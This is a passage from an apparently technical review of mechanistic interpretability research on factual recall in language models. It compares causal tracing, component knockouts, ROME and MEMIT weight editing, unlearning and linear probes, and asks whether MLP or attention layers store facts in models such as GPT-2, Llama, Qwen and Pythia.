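| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
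| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Severing attention had the smallest effect in the two Qwen-based models and the largest in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues first located recall in the MLPs. These figures do not show that Qwen models are an exception.

### Why restoring and severing disagree

Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more than the severing test. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, while severing an MLP interrupts the only computation at that position. This is possible, but the design of the severing test suggests another reason.

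The researchers add noise to every token of the subject and restore the running vector at only one of them, say "Needle". Even when attention at "Needle" isn't severed, the vector it reads from "Space" is noisy, so severing it can't remove information that was already unavailable. But an MLP reads only the vector at its own position, which is clean, so severing it removes everything it would have computed from that vector.

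Restoring an attention output directly, by contrast, puts back all the information about the name at once, because the saved output comes from the clean run, in which attention could read the whole name. An attention layer that mainly gathers the parts of a name would therefore have a large effect when restored and a small one when severed, which is the pattern in Qwen.

Choe and colleagues tested whether Qwen's early attention matters only because it gathers the tokens of a name. If so, its importance should disappear when the name is a single token. They built 100 new prompts with single-token subjects and repeated the restoration. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two small Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, so gathering name tokens can't be the whole explanation.

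However, this does not establish that early attention stores the answers. A head can attend to the subject's own token and write a copy of its embedding. In a corrupted run, restoring that output would give the later MLPs an undamaged copy of "France", which they could then map to "Paris". To tell whether the answer came from attention or from the later MLPs, one would have to check whether the restored attention output already contains "Paris".

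### Exceptions within the families

The difference doesn't follow model families exactly. Blocking early MLPs did the most damage in Llama-3.1-8B, but blocking early attention did the most in Llama-3.2-3B. Restoring attention in Llama-3.2-3B had no clear effect, so the two methods give different results for this model too. Restoring early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large, but not in the smaller GPT-2 models. Choe and colleagues call the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen inconsistent.

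Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in the first two models, or that these models might have to process the subject's name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers (28 and 44, compared with 48 in GPT-2 XL). The number of layers can't explain everything, because Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect when they restored outputs in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which have only 12 and 24 layers.

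Choe and colleagues also compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type, tokeniser and vocabulary size. None of these separates the two groups. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, have MLPs of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 hidden units) and the same type of attention, but they placed recall in early MLPs in Llama and in early attention in Qwen. They suspect that a combination of design choices and training explains the difference.

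The distilled models mostly behaved like the models they were based on. A Llama-based DeepSeek model relied on early MLPs, while the smallest Qwen-based one relied on early attention. The pattern therefore seems to come from the original model's design or pretraining and to persist through later training.

### The same tests on newer models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides a check on Qwen by applying causal tracing to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with a larger pool of 1,209 facts. It kept only the facts that each model got right and restored ten layers at a time. Early attention also contributed in Qwen, but MLPs still had the largest effect at the last subject token.

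*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also covers two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. One of them, Dream, started from Qwen2.5's weights and showed the same additional effect of early attention. This fits the evidence from the distilled models that models inherit the pattern.

The diffusion models had weaker peaks than the models they were paired with, even for facts that both gave a similar probability. Restoring the most effective place in LLaDA, the other diffusion model, recovered only 18 to 57 per cent as much as in Llama. The researchers take this to mean that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. To check the location, they set ten MLP outputs at a time to zero in both diffusion models. The layers where this did the most damage closely matched those found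 by tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many restorations from the model's gradients. In every language model it covers, both early MLPs and early attention layers mattered at the subject's tokens. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removed attention and MLPs in turn and found that MLPs contributed more to predicting factual tokens.

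Qwen 2.5 therefore seems to depend on early attention more than some other models do. But whether its attention matters more than its MLPs depends on the model and the test.

### What a large effect can mean

A limitation of all these tests is that if the model no longer gives the right answer when a module is blocked, the module may have supplied the subject's identity rather than the answer.

To recall that Tim Duncan played basketball, a model has to combine two tokens, since many other people are called Tim or Duncan. Only attention can move information about "Tim" to the position of "Duncan", so blocking it there would stop the model from recalling the sport even if the attention weights stored nothing about basketball.

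Google DeepMind's interpretability team separated these two jobs in *Fact Finding* (2023), which studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Each athlete played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

The team found that attention in the first two layers collected the tokens of the athlete's name at its last position. When they replaced the attention outputs from the third layer on with their averages, the sport was still nearly as easy to read from the vector at that position, even though only the MLPs could then add anything specific to the athlete. The sport was hard to read after the first two layers, but after five more MLPs a linear readout was right about 90 per cent of the time.

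Later in the model, an attention head read the sport from the last name token. The team replaced the rest of the model with a linear classifier built from this head's value-output matrix and the unembedding, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. Combining both simplifications gave 85 per cent accuracy with the same five MLPs, and up to 94 per cent with more.

They could also simplify the first two layers. For two-token names, adding one fixed vector for the first name to another for the last name was enough, with a modest loss of accuracy. This sum can't contain a fact about Tim Duncan in particular, so the later MLPs have to recognise the combination of names.

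This is much stronger evidence for storage in MLP weights than a large restoration effect, because the team removed most of the other places the answer could have come from. But the case is narrow. There are only three sports, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and one part of a name can sometimes suggest the sport. The team conjectures that models recall other kinds of facts in a similar way, but did not test this.

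An MLP can also matter for reasons other than storing facts. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task. The Google DeepMind team regards the first MLP in Pythia as a second set of token embeddings. If so, restoring its output would mainly give later layers information about which word is at that position.

### Facts that need several layers

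The three-step account suggests that early layers complete the subject's vector and attention then reads the answer from it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tested this more closely in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model.

To find the earliest layer after which the subject's vector needed no further changes, the researchers first copied the vector from one layer into all later ones and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The earliest such layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier findings that the model finishes the necessary changes early.

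They then looked for the smallest set of layers that still produced the answer. At all other layers up to that point, they replaced the subject's vector with that of a different subject. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they used Bill Gates's vector. Most facts needed several layers, but not always neighbouring ones. The set skipped at least one layer in 33 per cent of cases in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen.

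The finished vector alone was often not enough. When the researchers gave it to all later layers but replaced the earlier vectors with those of another subject, Llama got 44.5 per cent of the answers wrong and Qwen 56 per cent. In about half of the cases in Llama, attention at later positions also had to read the subject's vector at an intermediate step. Around 15 per cent of all sets needed this as early as the first layer, when the model has done little of the work of computing the answer. Attention at later positions therefore seems to collect information about the subject in stages, not only once the vector is complete.

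On this basis, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* calls the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Its experiments are a good argument against assigning a fact to one layer, but a weaker one against storage in MLPs generally, because each step keeps or replaces what a whole layer computes, attention and MLP together. A necessary layer might retrieve part of the answer, or only convert the vector into a form that another layer needs.

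### Looking inside an MLP block

Many newer models divide their MLP blocks into experts, so even successfully restoring a whole block doesn't identify the weights responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced such blocks at the last position of the prompt. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested that choice on another 128.

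In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, restoring one expert in layer 44 gave about half the benefit of restoring the whole block. The benefit disappeared when Lu and colleagues used the expert's output from a different fact, so the output carried information specific to the fact. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than the other active one. Restoring both active experts worked better, on average, than restoring other pairs.

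Even the specific effect in Qwen3 was partial, raising the probability of the right answer in 67 per cent of cases but never enough to make it the model's first choice. Layer 44 is close to the end of the 48-layer model, so attention may already have delivered the answer by then, and the expert could be strengthening it rather than retrieving it. Lu and colleagues state that their effects do not identify where the model stores knowledge.

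## Editing facts in the weights of pretrained models

Restoring or blocking an activation affects a single run of the model. An edit changes the weights, so it also affects prompts that the researchers never tried.

### ROME: a new value for one key

Meng and colleagues edited MLP weights to test the conclusion they had drawn from causal tracing. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory like Kohonen's. W maps a key, the hidden-unit activations at the subject's last token, to a value, the vector that the MLP adds at that position.

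To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, ROME first finds a key k and a new value v:

- **Key.** It averages the hidden activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over texts with different random beginnings.
- **Value.** It uses gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the rest of the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.

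It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is the sum of the outer products of all stored keys with themselves, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the edit changes the output by Λ times the scalar kᵀC⁻¹k′, and C⁻¹ keeps this scalar small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

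The earlier example with two overlapping inputs shows what C⁻¹ does. If France is (1, 0) and Italy is (0.6, 0.8), C⁻¹k for France is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with France is 1 and with Italy is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edit changes France's answer but not Italy's, even though the two vectors overlap. A real MLP has far more keys than dimensions, so some interference remains.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as "Gazi University is in Glasgow". They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the model still preferred the old answer for related subjects for which it was correct, such as other institutions in Ankara.

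| Model | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Old answer preferred for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one layer fine-tuned | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also produced the new answer, but it often spread to related subjects. ROME mostly avoided this.

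When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at different layers and token positions, the edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where they had found the largest effects by tracing. They took this match as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, also from 2022, inserts thousands at once. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes it, MEMIT stacks the new keys into a matrix K and the target values into a matrix M, and adds

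(M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

to the second matrix of each of several MLPs, which share the required change between them. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, compared the two methods after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEMIT scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on related subjects. ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three, which is no better than choosing between the old and new answers at random.

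### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two methods also agree for individual facts. If tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first fact and at layer 17 for the second.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and applied ROME to each one at nine different layers in turn. For every fact and layer, they recorded two numbers:

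- **Tracing effect:** how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.
- **Edit success:** how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

They then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
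| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, tracing results add almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13).

The 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks because edits succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures there. This left little variation for tracing to predict, but tracing explained only about 2 per cent of even that remainder. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with scores for paraphrases and related subjects.

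They then made the editing task more like tracing. In separate experiments, they erased the right answer, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had produced when the subject was corrupted. In the task most like tracing, they edited the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted subject. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

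### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

These results may mean that causal tracing finds activations that carry the answer but doesn't locate the weights that store it. Hase and colleagues lean towards a version of this interpretation, and conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions.

Another reading is that tracing may correctly locate a fact, but an edit doesn't have to be made there. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose the MLP in layer 16 raises the score of "Paris" by 5, and an edit to layer 6 raises the score of "Rome" by 8. The model now answers "Rome", although the weights in layer 16 still raise the score of "Paris".

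ROME is well suited to this kind of override. Its search for v takes account of everything the later layers do, and continues until "Rome" is the model's top prediction. This vector need not resemble anything the layer produced before, as long as later layers can turn it into the new answer. Such vectors probably exist at most layers.

Like the constructions of Nichani and colleagues, a successful edit proves that a layer can hold a fact, but it doesn't prove that training stored the fact there.

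Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrate the problem for a different behaviour, truthfulness. They used classifiers to choose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. A simple change to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of change to random heads often had no effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits were each as effective as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model, although none of those five heads had stood out in the classifier results.

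Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a fact with one answer, so these numbers don't directly apply to it. They do show that a failed edit is also weak evidence, because a better edit in the same place might have worked.

### Whether the old answer survives

The score that Hase and colleagues used measures how strongly the model gives the new answer, so an edit that only overrides the old fact can score as well as one that replaces it at its source. Distinguishing them requires testing what remains of the old answer.

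Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, ran such tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They reused the athletes from Google DeepMind's earlier work and looked for the MLPs after which a linear classifier could suddenly predict an athlete's sport from the model's vectors. They fine-tuned only these "fact lookup" MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model, all MLPs, random parts, or a similar number of weights in the places that causal tracing identified.

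Edits to the lookup MLPs were harder to undo than edits guided by causal tracing. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten sports after tracing-guided edits, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. After tracing-guided edits, classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost every time.

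These results fit the override interpretation well. Guo and colleagues found that tracing tended to select the components that turn a retrieved fact into an output. Changing those components leaves retrieval intact. The location of an edit can therefore matter a great deal, even though Hase and colleagues could not detect this effect from the new answer's probability.

The test with classifiers is partly circular, since Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to choose the lookup MLPs. The retraining and multiple-choice tests don't have this problem. However, edits restricted to the MLPs that tracing selected were among those with the worst results, so the experiment mainly distinguishes some MLPs from others. Guo and colleagues did not test attention weights alone, so attention in the same layers may also have held the athletes' sports.

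Some evidence suggests that attention helps the old answer return after an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined edited models that could still revert to the original answer. At the last position, MLP layers consistently lowered the original answer's probability, while some late attention layers raised it sharply. The paper measured this rise by applying the unembedding to the vectors before and after the attention output matrix. But the vector before that matrix isn't in the form the unembedding normally takes as input, so part of the rise could come from the change of form. Attention could also be copying the old answer from the subject's position, where unedited layers still supply it.

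Attention can deliver an edited answer in the same way. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits in several methods. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, and attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. If an edit changed only MLP weights, the attention layers' parameters are unchanged, so attention must be responding to a new vector at the subject. The part of a model that promotes an answer is therefore not necessarily the part that was edited to store it.

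### Editing the attention weights

If a successful edit shows that the edited weights can store a fact, editing attention can test whether attention stores facts in a pretrained model. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where attention had its largest tracing effect. The edited model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France, whereas the model edited with ROME described a symbol of Rome.

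"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that late attention predicts particular words while MLPs recall facts. The comparison is unfair to attention because the attention and MLP edits used different methods and different layers. The attention edit used fine-tuning with a tight limit on how far each weight could move. Fine-tuning an MLP with a similar limit also generalised badly, and the model preferred the new answer on only 48.7 per cent of paraphrases.

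Li and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J using a variant of MEMIT that normally changes only MLP weights. In one test, they also updated the attention output matrices with the same formula. After 10,000 edits, updating both raised the score on paraphrases slightly, from 92.8 to 93.5 per cent, but lowered the score on related subjects from 71.4 to 68.6 per cent. They infer that attention mostly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, along with a small number of facts.

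The experiment does not fully support this inference. The MLP edits already succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the original prompts, so the attention edits could barely improve on that rate. Adding them also increased the total change to the model, which could explain the harm to related subjects regardless of where the facts were stored.

A later method divides the change between the two modules instead of adding to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, multiply the attention update by a number α and the MLP update by 1 − α. They set α from causal tracing, at 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. With 500 edits at once on a question-answering dataset, this gave slightly better results than MEMIT:

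| Model | Edit success, MEMIT | Edit success, joint edit | Unrelated answers unchanged, MEMIT | Unrelated answers unchanged, joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.6% | 86.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 92.1% | 32.5% | 34.4% |

Unlike in GPT-J, including attention in the edit did not harm unrelated facts, probably because the MLP update shrank to compensate. The smaller MLP update alone might have produced some of the benefit.

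Liu and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that attention stores facts, especially in the early layers of Qwen. If so, Qwen should gain more than Mistral, since tracing gave attention three times the share in Qwen that it did in Mistral. Averaged over batches of 100, 300 and 500 edits, however, success rose by 1.7 points in Qwen and 2.4 in Mistral. Qwen had less room to improve, so the result neither supports nor refutes their account. Raising α beyond a moderate level made edits less successful. The attention output matrix is much smaller than the MLP's second matrix, which may limit how much of the change it can absorb.

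*Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) adds small corrections to attention heads after a MEMIT edit of 1,000 facts, and finds that correcting about 16 heads usually works best. It also reuses corrections trained on one set of facts when inserting a second set. These corrections can't contain the answers for the second set, so any benefit from reusing them would come from better extraction, not from storage.

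### The same association in an MLP unit and an attention channel

In the most direct comparison, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tried to write the same kind of association into either the MLP or the attention module of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Each association linked two common words, A and B, so that the model would predict B after A. Oskin calculated the new weights without training and put them in either one hidden unit of an MLP or one channel of an attention head (a single dimension of its value vector).

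An edit succeeded if it moved B into the top ten predictions after A, did not make B more likely elsewhere, and raised the model's loss on other text by less than 10 per cent. By this standard, 32 per cent of the MLP edits and 10 per cent of the attention edits succeeded. At the weakest strength that worked, editing an MLP unit moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss by a quarter of one per cent. Editing an attention channel needed eight times the strength and raised the loss by about 10 per cent.

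Oskin attributes the difference to the head's averaging over positions, which dilutes the edit. The edited channel's response to A was only about a third as distinct as the MLP unit's. In a separate test, choosing the head that most sharply picked up A raised the success rate from 1 to 8 per cent. An attention edit thus depends heavily on whether the existing query-key weights direct attention to the right position.

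The task favours the MLP because A is always the current word, which the MLP can read directly. This is more like Chen and colleagues' example of predicting "the" after "to" than like recalling a fact whose subject appears earlier in the prompt.

To install an association that depended on an earlier word, Oskin edited an attention head and an MLP unit two layers later. The head detected the earlier word and wrote a marker, which the MLP unit read before promoting the answer. In 24 test cases, the answer had a median rank of 29 when the earlier word was present and 4,970 when it was not. In 54 per cent of the cases, at least one setting brought the answer into the top ten while keeping the rise in loss below 10 per cent. A trained model can therefore store the answer in an MLP and use attention to carry the signal from the earlier word when someone installs both parts by hand. Oskin did not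 try storing the answer in the head's own value-output weights instead.

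## Comparing the steps of recall in toy and pretrained models

Edits show which weights can hold a fact, but not the order in which a model normally uses its layers to recall one. This order is the biggest difference between toy and pretrained models. The table uses the prompt "France has the capital city of", which puts the subject before the relation. It lists the steps from (France, capital) to Paris in the two one-layer constructions of Nichani and colleagues and in the three-step account that Geva and colleagues gave for GPT models.

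| | Toy MLP construction | Toy attention construction | Account from pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Attention copies "France" and "capital" to the last position | One head finds "France" and another finds "capital" | MLPs at "France" add Paris, euro and other associations to its vector |
| Then | The MLP looks up the pair and writes Paris | The heads write Paris + euro and Paris + Tokyo | Attention brings "capital" to the last position |
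| Finally | Paris has the highest score | Paris has two votes and wins | A head at the last position reads Paris from the vector at "France" |
| Weights that supply the answer | MLP | Value-output matrices | Mainly early and middle MLPs |
| Order | Transport, then lookup | Both in one operation | Lookup, then transport |

The account from pretrained models is still the usual starting point. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) calls it the canonical picture, but notes that later work found several mechanisms whose outputs are summed.

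### The same store in a different order

In both the toy MLP construction and the pretrained account, the fact is stored in MLP weights, which supply "Paris", and attention moves vectors between positions. But in the toy model, attention moves the words before the answer is looked up, while in the pretrained model it moves the answer after the lookup.

The toy MLP receives both "France" and "capital", so it can return a single answer. In the example prompt, an MLP at "France" has no information about which relation will follow, because each position in a GPT-style model only receives information from itself and earlier positions. It has to add everything about France that the model might need later.

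That collection closely resembles the list of answers that the "France" head writes in the attention construction. One could therefore describe the pretrained account as a mixture of the two toy models, with the attention construction's list stored in MLP weights. This is an inference from comparing the steps, and no experiment has shown it.

The number of facts to store stays the same, but the vector at "France" now has to hold R answers, one for each relation. If the answer vectors are random, the cross-talk is around √(R/d). With 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.1 for ten relations and 0.3 for 100. The toy MLP avoids this cross-talk by writing only one answer.

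In the prompt "The capital of France is", attention can bring "capital" to the position of "France", where later MLPs could use both words. The toy order would then be possible at the subject's position. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* compared relation-first and subject-first prompts in Llama and Qwen and found no strong trend, but only a few of its prompts put the subject first.

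### Evidence for the toy order in GPT-2 small

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a sequence much closer to the toy MLP construction. They gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts that asked for the capitals of 15 countries in 15 wordings. When they applied the unembedding to the last position after each layer, the country's name became prominent in layer 9 and the capital overtook it in layer 10. One head in each of these layers attended mainly to the country and copied its name to the last position.

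Lv and colleagues conclude that a late MLP then turns "France" into "Paris", like a function that takes a country and returns its capital. They base this on a regression that approximates each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the layer's input and the outputs of its attention heads, plus a constant vector. In some late layers, the constant vector pushes the prediction towards the right answer.

The regression is weak evidence that the MLP looks up the capital. Its constant term is the same for every country, so that term can favour capitals in general but can't by itself produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. Those differences would have to come from the other terms, which include the vectors that attention delivered.

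The layer 9 head is one possible source. When Lv and colleagues applied its value-output matrix to the vector at the country's position, they found correct capitals among the five highest-scoring words. The matrix produced some capitals even from a country's embedding before any layer had changed it. This head's weights therefore seem to hold a few of the facts.

### Votes in a pretrained model

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found something in Pythia-2.8B similar to the toy attention model's votes. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", for ten relations and kept only facts whose right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

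A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so they could split it into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens, then use the unembedding to calculate how much each part added to a word's score. They called a head a subject head if the subject's part added more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation's part, a relation head if the relation's part added more than ten times as much as the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise.

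- **Subject heads** write words associated with the subject, often regardless of the question. One of them still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- **Relation heads** raise many answers of the right type, such as countries, and mostly ignore the subject. Exchanging the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes did not make the model worse at naming their sports, on average.
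- **Mixed heads** do both. They tend to favour the right answer when they read the subject, and often when they read the relation too.
- **MLPs at the last position** also raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the right one.

The model's wrong guesses fit this description. When asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, Pythia ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Of the three, only France is both a country and linked to the tower. Belgium is a country with no link to it, and Paris is the city where it stands.

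Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lowered the score. The MLP figure covers only what MLPs add directly at the last position, so it excludes the information that earlier MLPs add to the subject's vector.

These shares do not measure how much of the fact each part stores. A relation head that raises France and Belgium equally adds to France's score but not to its lead over Belgium. That lead must come mostly from the subject and mixed heads, while the relation heads and MLPs help France score higher than words such as "Paris" and "iron".

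Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured how much the loss increased:

| Prompt | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| "has the capital city of" | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

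For countries, removing heads that hardly distinguish one subject from another caused the largest increase. A component can therefore be essential for a correct answer without storing anything about the subject.

They illustrate the general idea with a model that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a third always subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only if the number meets both conditions. They speculate that such sums are easier for models than a longer chain of steps.

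Votes might also explain one of Geva and colleagues' main results, that the answer is often the top word in an attention layer's output. They measured whole layers, and *InversionView* (2024) suggests that several heads could together produce this result without any one of them selecting the answer. That study interprets an activation by finding other inputs that produce a similar one. It examined 25 heads and found that they mostly moved a subject's most important attribute, but it warns that other models may work differently.

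Popovič and Färber found related evidence in Llama and Qwen models. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using the attention heads' outputs just before the answer. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with the full outputs, but only about 65 per cent with the part that came from the subject's last token. Most of the information about the relation therefore came from other words. The 65 per cent is still well above the 20 per cent expected by chance, but the subject alone can narrow down the possible relations, since a film can have a director but not a spouse.

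### How closely this resembles the toy attention model

The toy and pretrained models compute the output in nearly the same way, since only the right answer gets support from both the subject and the relation. The attention-only construction that Vasudeva and colleagues describe also has separate subject and relation heads. In Pythia, however, the contributions to the output are less equal, and some come from the MLPs.

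The toy model and Pythia may store facts quite differently. In the toy model, the subject head receives the plain embedding of "France", so its value-output matrix must store the answers. Pythia's subject heads receive a vector that many earlier layers have changed. Chughtai and colleagues applied one such head's value-output matrix to this vector and got basketball for Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. The matrix could be storing each athlete's sport, or the vector could already contain the sport in a form that the matrix converts into an output word.

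For athletes, the second explanation is more likely. The last token of "Michael Jordan" is only "Jordan", so earlier layers must at least have combined the name's tokens to identify him. In Google DeepMind's study of athletes, which used the same model, a few early MLPs were enough to make the sport readable from the vector. For capitals in GPT-2 small, the plain-embedding test by Lv and colleagues suggests that a head supplies some of the answers itself. Finding votes at the output therefore doesn't show whether attention or MLPs store the facts.

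The ten relations in the prompts also leave out the hardest case for votes, which is a pair of questions about one subject whose answers are different but of the same type, such as the cities where Mozart was born and died. Fixed votes can't answer both questions correctly for everyone, as the earlier example with Salzburg and Vienna showed, so a language model that gets such pairs right must use more than fixed votes.

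Chughtai and colleagues saw a few subject heads pay more attention to the subject when the question asked for the kind of information those heads write. One did so when the prompt asked for a country or city. The relation can therefore affect which of the subject's answers reach the output, as well as directly raising the scores of possible answers.

The second was in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One of its heads attended only to the relation's tokens, but it raised the score of basketball for Michael Jordan and of soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every athlete. Evidently, earlier attention had moved information about the athlete to the word "sport". A later MLP at that word could in principle use the subject and relation together to look up the fact, as in the toy MLP construction,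 but the experiment did not test this.

### Reading answers from the subject's vector

If MLPs collect a subject's answers before attention selects one, several answers should be readable from the subject's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tested this on five pretrained models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

Ravfogel and colleagues used 4,610 subjects (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages) and 42 relations. For each relation and layer, they fitted a linear map, or probe, from the subject's vector to the output vector of the answer's first token. They trained it on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising the test subjects.

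They scored the probes by how often the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary and by its mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Subjects | Reciprocal rank, token embeddings | Reciprocal rank, best layer | Right token first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
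| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

Guessing at random from the vocabulary would be right about once in 100,000 cases, which is a very low baseline. A probe for a person's main language could do much better by always answering "English". Ravfogel and colleagues report the score of such a constant answer for a second dataset, T-REx, which links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They kept only the T-REx facts that the model could recall. Across three models, the probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, whereas always giving the most common answer would be right in 14 to 18 per cent.

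When the subject is a person, probes on the token embeddings reach almost two thirds of the best layer's score, so some of the information the probes detect comes from the name itself. The rise above that level is better evidence than the total score that the layers add information about the subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer at roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the model's depth, but their detailed results are much more scattered. Of the 25 combinations of model and category, only four peak in that range, 11 peak at the last layer, and a few peak about a quarter of the way through. Scores often level off in the upper layers, so small differences can move the peak a long way. On T-REx, the overall score peaks at about 75 per cent of the depth in all three models.

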